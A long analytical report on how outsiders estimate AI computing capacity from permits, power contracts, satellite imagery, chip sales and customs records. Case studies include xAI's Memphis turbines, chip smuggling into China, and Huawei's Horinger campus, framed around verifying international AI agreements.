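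The Department of Energy has urged continuous tracking of whether each project enters service or is delayed, reduced or canceled, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). The department aimed to charge the right customers for new power plants. But if grid operators published these records, outsiders would learn more from them than from another total. Analysts could finally calculate what share of requests turn into data centers, and how much smaller those data centers are than their developers first proposed.

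### Power contracts and company accounts

A power-purchase agreement is a stronger sign of commitment than a grid request, because the buyer promises to pay for years. Companies often announce the deal but keep the contract private. In September 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years. The reactor can produce about 835 MW, but Microsoft planned to count that output against the electricity use of its data centers across PJM's region. The deal showed that Microsoft expected to need a lot of power there, but not how large any one site would be.

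A power contract is more informative about a single site when the data center connects directly to the power plant. Such arrangements can require a change to the plant's grid agreement, which FERC has to approve in public. Troutman Energy Report covers a case at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where the parties wanted to raise the load of a neighboring data center from 300 to 480 MW. FERC rejected the change in November 2024. The filing gave an exact figure for the site's next stage, but not its full planned size. Talen, the plant's owner, had given the full size as up to 960 MW when it sold the data center campus to Amazon.

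Disputes also reveal plans. In August, Utility Dive (2026) reported on FERC filings in which Microsoft and the developer PowerHouse Hillwood challenged the terms of electricity service for data centers they planned in Wisconsin and Illinois. Companies satisfied with their terms have no reason to file such complaints, so this evidence turns up by chance.

Financial reports cover more projects in less detail. Public companies in the United States must publish accounts every quarter, but a cloud company usually gives its total spending on data centers, not the cost of each site. Utilities can be more specific about their own regions. CenterPoint, which serves the Houston area, told investors in July 2026 that it expected its load to grow 50% by the end of 2029. It also said that about 14 GW of projects in its territory were likely to qualify for "Batch Zero", ERCOT's first joint study of large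 requests (Walton, 2026, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*). A utility knows which customers have land and money, so its estimate is more reliable than the raw queue. But investors reward utilities for growth, which gives managers a reason to be optimistic.

### Hidden owners

Companies often keep their names off the early documents so that landowners don't raise their prices and neighbors and competitors don't find out too soon. They usually act through a subsidiary with an uninformative name, such as Sidecat LLC, which Meta used in New Albany, Ohio. The subsidiary buys the land and signs the applications, and its public registration may list only a lawyer's or agent's address, so an analyst can read the complete air permit for a large data center without learning which company will use it.

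Before describing a project to a mayor or county staff, a developer asks them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The officials can then negotiate over land, water and taxes, and even bring a rezoning to a vote, without telling residents who the company is. Local governments may also withhold figures on a company's behalf. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google's data centers used, arguing that the amount was a trade secret. The city gave in the following year and released the records, which showed that Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water.

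A tax notice, a contractor's website or the distinctive shape of the building usually reveals the owner before the site opens. Texas is also trying to end this kind of secrecy for projects waiting to connect to its grid. Data centers that don't disclose their ownership in the governor's audit could be refused a connection, according to Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*.

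The user of the chips is harder to identify than the owner of the building, because AI companies rent much of their computing and the rental contracts need no permit. A hidden name affects estimates of a site's size less, since the generators listed in an air permit have the same capacity whether Meta applies under its own name or as Sidecat LLC.

### On-site power

Grid records miss electricity that a data center generates for itself. If a site uses 300 MW and its own turbines supply 250 MW, the utility delivers only 50 MW. In December 2025, FERC found that the rules grid operator PJM uses to plan how much generation the region needs did not fully account for such customers, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. Outsiders who rely on PJM's data will also undercount these sites if PJM does.

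In May 2025, the Memphis utility reported that it was supplying xAI with 150 MW for Colossus 1. That spring, the site also had as many as 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of up to 421 MW, according to De Chant (2025), in *xAI gets permits for 15 natural gas generators at Memphis data center*. The utility's figure alone would have covered only about a quarter of the power available to the site.

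Gas turbines normally need an air permit, so a company that burns gas to avoid the grid queue should appear in the air agency's files instead. In Memphis, xAI took about six months to appear in those files.

### The Memphis turbines

When xAI arrived in Memphis in June 2024, it argued that its turbines needed no permits because they were temporary and too small, and the county health department agreed, according to E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*. The company applied for permits the following winter, about six months after the turbines began running. None of the turbines had a permit until July 2025, as Wittenberg (2025) reported in *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer*. This history differs from the account by the Federation of American Scientists, which presents the case as a simple breach in which xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines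 in 2024 and installed 35.

The Southern Environmental Law Center's evidence against xAI included aerial photographs of the site, one of them dated March 31, 2025. The Federation of American Scientists reports 35 visible turbines. A photograph can't show whether a turbine is running, but in April the law center also released thermal images. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reports that these images showed xAI had been operating more than 30 turbines.

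That month the health department invited public comments on xAI's application for 15 permanent turbines. Soon after the comment period closed, the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, said that the site had reached full capacity and that some of the temporary turbines would be removed, the Memphis Flyer reported. The department approved the 15 permanent turbines on July 2 and required equipment to reduce their emissions. Images from about that time still showed 24 turbines on the site, according to *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. The federation counted 12 in a satellite image from October.

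| Date | Turbines on the site | Turbines with a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 35 | 0 |
| July 2025 | 24 | 15 |
| October 2025 | 12 | 15 |

One flight settled a factual question that the county's files could not, and later images tracked the removal. The federation concludes from the last count, 12 machines, that xAI was complying with its permit. The count is consistent with that, but a count from above doesn't show whether the machines were the approved models or had working emission controls.

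It is less clear that being caught made xAI remove the turbines. Residents and environmental groups had complained loudly, and the federation credits them with the removal. But xAI had always described most of the turbines as a stopgap until it had enough grid power, and the utility expected to deliver another 150 MW that fall, so xAI might have removed them at about the same time without the complaints.

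The legal argument continued after the turbines were gone. On July 16, 2025, the law center appealed to the county's air pollution board on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green. The appeal challenged both the new permit and the county's tolerance of the earlier turbines, according to the NAACP (2025). In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency confirmed that large gas turbines require permits, which the NAACP took as proof that temporary machines had never been exempt. By then the count of 35 turbines had been public for about nine months, and neither side had seriously disputed it while they argued over whether the rule applied.

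By this time xAI had repeated the pattern a few miles away. It powered its second cluster, Colossus 2, with turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval, according to Epoch AI notes quoted by 404 Media. Earlier documents showed that xAI was considering 40 to 90 turbines for the site. The turbines started up in late 2025, and Floodlight reported from thermal drone footage that the company was breaking clean air rules there. Mississippi issued a permit on March 10, 2026, for a plant where xAI planned 41 turbines, according to the NAACP (2026). In both states, an observer who relied on approved permits would have learned of each power plant months after it started.

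The Memphis case suggests that governments checking on each other could observe turbines easily but would have more trouble defining and enforcing the rules. The turbines were in the open and easy to count, and the law center had publicly reported at least 18 of them by August 2024. Yet xAI ran turbines there for about a year before any of them had a permit. The parties also had not agreed which turbines needed permits. Two governments could avoid that problem by deciding in advance whether temporary equipment counts toward a limit and how soon a party has to declare it.

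### Combining documents and images

Meta spread its Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, over weatherproof tents, rented halls and its own buildings, in a business park it shares with Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI estimated the cluster's power at 691 MW using land-use maps, gas turbine permits, and satellite and aerial images of the cooling equipment, according to 404 Media. It needed the maps and permits to tell which buildings Meta was using, and the images to tell how much cooling equipment was in place.

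Documents are better evidence of future plans, such as a second phase on land that nobody has cleared. They can also show that buildings that look unrelated from above share an owner or power supply. Images are better for checking whether the company followed its plan. Microsoft's permits at Fairwater in Wisconsin would have looked the same after construction of the second phase stopped, and xAI's application for 15 turbines did not mention the other 20. An American analyst can compare documents with images for most large domestic sites, but few comparable public documents exist for Chinese sites.

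## Counting AI chips from sales and shipment records

Permits and satellite images are evidence about particular sites. Analysts can also estimate the world's total AI computing capacity from the output of chip factories, without locating any data centers.

### A narrow supply chain

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon called dies. Logic dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic dies for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and does most of the advanced packaging that joins them to the memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the HBM outside China.

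The supply of each of these inputs limits how many chips can be made. Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into dies, from TSMC's revenue. It estimates packaging supply from reported factory capacity, and memory supply from suppliers' disclosures and market shares. It then calculates how much of each input the chips on its sales list would have needed, allowing for the months between making a wafer and shipping a chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes this as a cross-check on the sales figures. If the chips would have needed more memory than the world produced, for example, the sales estimate must be too high. Because the supply figures are also estimates, the comparison can reveal only large errors.

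### From revenue to chips

The main count begins with company accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue from "compute", which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next nine months. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of this is hardware, divides it among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and applies one formula to each model:

Chips = compute revenue × model's share of revenue / average price

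Take an imaginary quarter with $40 billion of compute revenue, 70% of it from GB200 chips at $37,000 each:

$40 billion × 70% = $28 billion

$28 billion / $37,000 ≈ 757,000 chips

757,000 × 2.5 ≈ 1.9 million H100e

Price is the weakest input because large customers negotiate their own prices. Epoch AI's range for the GB200 is $33,000 to $42,000, which would put the count between 667,000 and 848,000 chips.

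Nvidia has provided one good check on these estimates. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, the model's total was about 7% too low. The Blackwell figure on Huang's slide was 6 million and had to be halved, because he counted each of the two logic dies in a package as a separate chip.

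Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates how many it has from what it pays Broadcom, which helps design the chips and arranges their manufacture. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025. About 65% of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors, and Google probably accounted for $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin, at about $4,100 for the sixth generation and $12,000 for the seventh. At those prices, $12 billion would buy either 2.9 million of the older chip or 1 million of the newer one. The estimate of total computing capacity depends heavily on the mix of chips. In one revision, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5% but their computing capacity by 36%, mainly because it now thought Google had moved to more advanced chips sooner.

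Amazon's Trainium2 chip was a harder test because Epoch AI published its estimate before Amazon disclosed a figure. Epoch AI used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1 million of these chips. It then guessed how many more Amazon had elsewhere and published a total of 2.5 million in January 2026. A month later, Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure, and the error probably came mostly from the guesses about the other sites.

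Epoch AI estimates that the manufacturers it counts had together sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, more than half of it that year. The total excludes smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks hold less than 10% of the world's AI computing. Quarterly sales of computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that held through 2026, the year's sales would exceed 25 million H100e and bring the total to more than 45 million. Recent figures are consistent with that growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e, in the third quarter of 2026, double the computing capacity it shipped in the second.

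In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals for particular chips and quarters extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The database counts chips when the manufacturer delivers them, so its total includes chips that are not yet running. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest three months account for about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold. If chips take three months to go into service, that fifth is still in transit, in server factories or in unfinished data halls.

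### Who owns the chips

Nvidia tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half. Epoch AI divides that share among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If it had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate for 2025 to about 13%.

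CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, discloses much more. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of capacity, or 1.47 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's formula for estimating power from chips gives 1.45 kilowatts for an H100, about 1% less.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. About a quarter of Nvidia's share belongs to owners that Epoch AI doesn't list separately, including dozens of smaller cloud companies and projects backed by national governments. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't show who uses the chips or which countries they are in.

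Simple bookkeeping mistakes can produce errors as large as the biggest clusters. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted about 1 million H100e twice because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips from the "other" category. The error was about 5% of the world total and close to the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### What customs records add

Customs data can help locate chips because every legal shipment across a border is recorded in both countries. Epoch AI combined these records with domestic production figures to estimate where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China.

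The records describe goods by product code, and no code is specific to AI chips. World Trade Atlas, a trade statistics website, warns that the codes cover all processors, memory and computer assemblies. An analyst has to infer AI hardware from a sudden rise in value or from the countries involved.

Assembly in third countries makes chips harder to count from trade records. A logic die made in Taiwan may go into a server in Malaysia or Mexico before it reaches a data center in Texas. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. A jump that large almost certainly reflects AI servers. But Malaysia was both building data centers and suspected of being a smuggling route to China, and the export figures are consistent with either explanation.

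Comparing the importing and exporting countries' records can reveal possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But legitimate shipments of Malaysian servers through Hong Kong would produce a similar gap, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are headed.

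Records of individual shipments are more specific but cover very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, about half a percent of the value in the largest smuggling case American prosecutors have brought. C4ADS also found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts. It thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

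### Chips sold and chips located

Epoch AI gets its coverage figure of 46% (90% interval of 30% to 79%) by comparing the computing capacity at the sites in its database with its estimate of all AI chips in operation. The unlocated share is therefore about 54%, with a 90% interval of 21% to 70%.

Chips can be missing from the database without being hidden. The database prioritizes the largest sites, and many data centers below 100 MW are missing. It also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024, even well-known ones. Many of the missing chips must belong to large public companies that don't publish a list of addresses. Coverage has roughly tripled since November 2025, partly because huge new clusters have opened and partly because analysts looked for more of the existing ones. Coverage is probably worst in China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data on AI clusters, treats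 the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

The interval is still wide enough that a very large diversion could go unnoticed. If the total is the 20 million H100e sold through 2025, which is a low figure for today, between 4.2 and 14 million H100e would be unlocated. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100e, would be 5.5% of that total, so someone could divert enough chips to fill a second Colossus 2 without noticeably changing the coverage estimate.

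Finding more sites would not fully solve this problem. Suppose analysts had located every openly operated AI data center and knew exactly which chips each one held. They would then subtract those chips from the number sold to see how many were unaccounted for. If their sales total was 10% too low, they could overlook 2 million H100e, almost twice the capacity of Colossus 2. The sales count would have to be several times more accurate for this purpose, which manufacturers could make possible by disclosing exact shipments.

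### Smuggling into China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The best estimate is that smugglers have moved about 3% of the world total there, a share far too small to find by subtracting known chips from the total. Researchers therefore estimate smuggling from known cases and from the market for banned chips inside China.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Where sellers stated their stock, listings for whole servers averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. This implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Using a model that also drew on press reports, CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval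 from 20,000 to 800,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends this work with two parallel estimates. The first starts with chips leaving legitimate channels. Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. Epoch AI reduces the figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales it up, assuming that about a quarter of all diversion has become public. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which ranges from about 200 to 12,000.

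| Method | Smuggled through 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving legitimate channels | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Sellers in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reached a central figure of 452,000 H100e for the same period, according to Epoch AI. These estimates are not fully independent, because both ChinaTalk and Epoch AI built on the CNAS model. Epoch AI also took its detection rate largely from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The combined interval is narrower than either of the others partly because Epoch AI averaged the two, and averaging reduces only errors that the methods don't share. The lower end is better supported than the upper end because it is close to the total of the specific allegations. At the upper end, smugglers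 would have brought in more computing power than China bought legally and made at home.

Court cases have added quantities, dates and chip models. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) reported that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. Prosecutors say the company that bought the servers could not have stored or used so many. It is less clear how many reached China. Epoch AI reads the indictment as explicitly claiming that $510 million of servers did so in April and May 2025, while FDD gives $150 million for those two months. The charges are unproven, and they came about two years after the alleged scheme began, too late to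 reveal a large cluster while it was being built.

In the other large case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found about 86,000, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. That leaves about 50,000 chips (111,000 H100e) unaccounted for. Some may be in storage or at other sites, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. The gap was discovered only because Nvidia had both the sales records and access to the buildings.

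### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

China's own chips are harder to count than Nvidia's. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, is privately owned, and Epoch AI relies on outside analysts to estimate how many of its Ascend chips it makes. For 2025 these analysts disagreed about both the total and the mix of the older 910B and the more powerful 910C, as Epoch AI reports:

| Source | 910B | 910C | Total |
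|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | not given |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China. Even without the department's figure, estimates of total computing power vary widely because they assume different mixes of 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI counts a 910B as about 0.35 H100e and a 910C as about 0.77. At those rates, SemiAnalysis's numbers imply about 560,000 H100e, and those of Bernstein, an investment research firm, imply about 390,000. This is a difference of more than 40% in computing power, although the chip counts differ by 15%.

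Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and publishes exact sales figures. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of them were Cambricon's main AI product. They are equivalent to only about 29,000 H100s.

For 2026 the best guide to Huawei's output is its supply of memory. Before the United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. Its estimate of Huawei's 2026 production starts from each source of memory:

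| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary memory instead of HBM | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

The total matches the 1.5 million that The Wall Street Journal attributed to Huawei. It equals about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in the same year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. That projection depends on how fast the Chinese memory maker CXMT grows. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.

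The comparison is less lopsided for running finished models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* makes the same point about the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s legally. Together they count as only 224,000 H100e, yet an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving models.

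### Tracking chips or tracking data centers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, argues that states should track chips rather than data centers, for two reasons. The chip supply chain is narrow, and a few factories are easier to watch than thousands of buildings. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would regulate, because a limit on AI computing is in effect a limit on chips, while a building's size and power are only proxies for computing.

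The second reason is strong, because an observer who knows which chips a building contains doesn't have to guess their type from its power supply. At Google's Omaha site, the assumed chip type changes the estimate for identical buildings tenfold. The Megaspeed case also suggests that tracking can work when the manufacturer keeps good records and can inspect the buyer's sites. But a rival state would have to grant access to those records and sites. The sales records available to outsiders give totals for each manufacturer and don't track individual chips.

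Chips already sold are a serious problem for a registry. If governments began registering every new chip today and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the older, unregistered chips would make up 40% of the world's AI computing after one year and 16% after two. An agreement that restrained production would make that share fall more slowly. With sales frozen at their current level, it would still be about 55% after one year and 38% after two. Most of the older chips would eventually wear out or become obsolete, but Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years. The governments would have to find the older chips some other way, or accept a large unregistered stock during the agreement's first years.

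As China makes more of its own chips, they become harder to count from supply chain records. TSMC made many of the logic dies in Huawei's 2025 chips, and Samsung and SK Hynix made their memory, so records outside China covered much of the supply. Huawei is now shifting to dies from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and to memory from CXMT. These companies also have few factories, and inspectors could monitor them if China agreed. Without its consent, the United States would have to rely on estimates like those for 2025, which ranged from 200,000 to 805,000 chips. The bottleneck in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also an imperfect guide to production, since half of the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 use no HBM.

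Huawei's output is still small enough that these errors hardly affect the world total, but they matter much more in an agreement about China's largest clusters. Huawei may produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, enough for a site with four fifths of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The chips would be harder to find if they were spread over many small sites. At a single site, they would need more power and cooling than the same capacity in new Nvidia chips, and a satellite could photograph the power and cooling equipment regardless of who made the chips.

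## What the United States and China can see of each other's clusters

A Chinese analyst studying Colossus 2 can read Mississippi's air permit, the local news and Epoch AI's estimates online. An American studying one of Huawei's sites has a few satellite images and whatever the company or a local government has chosen to announce. This imbalance matters less to the two governments, because each also has its own ways of watching the other remotely without its cooperation, known as national technical means. Even a much weaker state can photograph a large American site from space. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* includes a picture of a nuclear power plant in Georgia taken by Khayyam, Iran's only high-resolution imaging satellite.

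### What China publishes

Outsiders can use Beijing's plans to work out where to look for Chinese clusters. In February 2022 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Compute, a program to move computing to western regions with plentiful renewable energy. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) traces the program through official documents, which name eight hubs and ten data center clusters. One of the ten is Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has since built a large AI cluster.

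Local governments announce individual projects, often at a signing or groundbreaking ceremony. Their announcements are better evidence of dates than of size, because officials gain prestige from big projects and many deals are only plans. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that Inner Mongolia has signed deals for about $27 billion of AI computing projects, but that figure doesn't show how much has been built.

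Tenders and project approvals can be more specific. Large projects in China need an energy review, and some provinces publish the results, including the expected electricity use. These reviews are the nearest Chinese equivalent of an American air permit. In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to identify plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in western China. The documents did not show whether the buyers obtained the chips, which American rules barred from China.

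Company filings are useful for listed firms such as Cambricon, but much less so for privately owned Huawei. Companies that train models often don't disclose their hardware either. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found no sign of the hardware behind at least 40% of top models. Some of the information it found appeared only in Chinese-language announcements.

Some Chinese sources have become harder to access from abroad. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign subscribers' access to some of its collections, including statistical yearbooks. Hanso cites many Chinese government pages through archived copies, which readers can still check if the originals move or disappear.

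China also has fewer independent groups that check the paperwork the way the law center did when it photographed xAI's turbines in Memphis. Most public documents about a Chinese site come from a company or an official with an interest in the project, so outsiders have to use satellite images to check them.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) shows what an outsider can learn this way. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated the campus at 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100 equivalents, at a cost of $6.4 billion. The estimate was based on seven high-resolution images, Epoch AI's cooling model, company disclosures and estimates of which chips were available.

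Workers began clearing three zones in October 2023, after an official ceremony. Two zones later had enough cooling equipment to suggest AI work. The third did not, and Epoch AI counts no AI computing there. Its estimates for the other two are:

| Building | Start of operation | Main evidence | IT power added | Computing capacity added (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | Finished structure, moving fans | 42 MW | 19,000 |
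| 4 | May 2026 | Finished structure, moving fans, parked cars | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | Finished structure, moving fans | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 (estimate) | Local government filing | 46 MW | 23,000 |
| 6 | February 2028 (projection) | Pace of earlier construction | 135 MW | 37,000 |

Epoch AI used colored artifacts in the images to tell that fans were spinning. Many imaging satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart. A roof stays still, so its three colors line up, but a spinning blade moves between exposures and leaves colored fringes. An analyst can't read a fan's speed from such a picture.

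Moving fans are better evidence of operation than a finished roof. In March 2026, Epoch AI judged that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity because its cooling towers were in place but had no visible water vapor above them, and a crane still stood over the building. By May, some fans showed colored artifacts in the images, suggesting they were moving, and cars were parked in front. But an operator may run fans during tests, and a moving fan doesn't show how many chips are working.

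To date Building 2, Epoch AI used a local government announcement that a "completion acceptance filing" had gone through around September 23. It treated the filing as the end of construction, since an August image had shown little work left, and added three months for installing servers.

No image could show how full the racks were, so Epoch AI multiplied each building's capacity by 76%, the reported rack occupancy for the Horinger New Area as a whole. Without that adjustment, its estimate for the campus would be about 107,000 H100e. Huawei's halls may be fuller or emptier than the area average.

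The type of chip is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that the campus uses a mix of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, and a 910C counts for more than twice as much as a 910B. Newer chips don't always count for more. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 Ascend 950 chips, but Epoch AI's figures imply only about 0.5 H100e for each, compared with 0.77 for the older 910C. An analyst who expected growth as steep as at Google's Omaha site would overestimate Building 6's computing power.

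Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, but 18% of its IT power. The power share is higher because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt and Epoch AI assumes that some racks are empty. An analyst who assumed that Horinger was as efficient as Colossus 2 would estimate its capacity at about 200,000 H100e, two and a half times Epoch AI's figure. Horinger is still smaller than the September 2024 version of Colossus 1, which had about 100,000 H100e.

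### Two projects in Ulanqab

Epoch AI's database includes a Chinese cluster larger than Horinger, on a campus in another part of Inner Mongolia owned by the data center company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts the campus at 221 MW and about 123,000 H100e. VNET has said that the campus is designed for large language models and handles training. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, as the likely owner and user of the chips, but marks both claims as "speculative".

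The evidence that this campus is running is weaker than the evidence for Horinger. Epoch AI dated the completion of four buildings from satellite images, then assumed that each began operating three months later. If the chips arrived late, the campus could have much less computing capacity than estimated, and satellite images would not show the difference. Epoch AI expects the campus to have nine buildings by late 2027, with a combined 700 MW and 388,000 H100e. That would be more than triple its present capacity, but about a third of what Colossus 2 has today.

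The site of VNET's campus is known but its user is uncertain, while the reverse is true of a project by DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned a data center of roughly one gigawatt in Ulanqab, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The Next Web notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the project and that the reports rely on unnamed sources.

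TechNode (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at its Inner Mongolian site. At 0.5 H100e each, they would provide about 80,000 H100e, roughly what Horinger has now. DeepSeek reportedly wants them to run finished models and has no plans to train on them. Satellite images should eventually show whether anyone is building a site of this size, but they can't confirm who will use it or whether the chips train models.

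### Why national totals differ

Adding up announced projects gives a much larger estimate of China's computing capacity than looking at a few well-studied sites. For *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), the intelligence company Strider and the American policy nonprofit SCSP searched Chinese-language sources for sites described as "intelligence computing" or "supercomputing" centers. They found 207 with Chinese owners, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. The 184 sites with capacity figures totaled more than 750 exaFLOPS (1 exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations per second). The Chinese government's target for AI computing in 2025 was 105 exaFLOPS.

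One reason for the difference is that the larger total includes projects that were not yet running. Another is numerical precision. Chips perform more operations per second when each number has fewer digits, so the same machine can have several ratings. An H100 performs half as many 16-bit as 8-bit operations per second, and far fewer 32-bit ones on its ordinary arithmetic units. The total of 750 exaFLOPS therefore converts into very different numbers of chips:

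| Precision of the stated figure | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|
| 8-bit | 380,000 |
| 16-bit | 760,000 |
| 32-bit | 11 million |

It is implausible that the data centers stated their capacity at 32 bits, because that would amount to more than half of all the AI computing that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But Hanso gives the national target for all types of computing, 300 exaFLOPS, as a 32-bit figure, and the AI target of 105 exaFLOPS is 35% of it. If the data centers stated their capacity at 16 bits, it can't be compared directly with the AI target. H100s rated at 750 exaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic would manage only about 50 in 32-bit arithmetic, less than half the AI target. The ratio is different for Chinese chips, so testing the claim that China would far exceed its goal requires a conversion for each type of chip.

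Strider and SCSP's total also looks small compared with the sales records. China's share of about 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022 would be roughly 2 million H100e by the end of 2025, and the total is less than half of that even at 16-bit precision. Their list only includes projects announced before March 2025, and it may leave out company data centers that nobody describes with the official terms.

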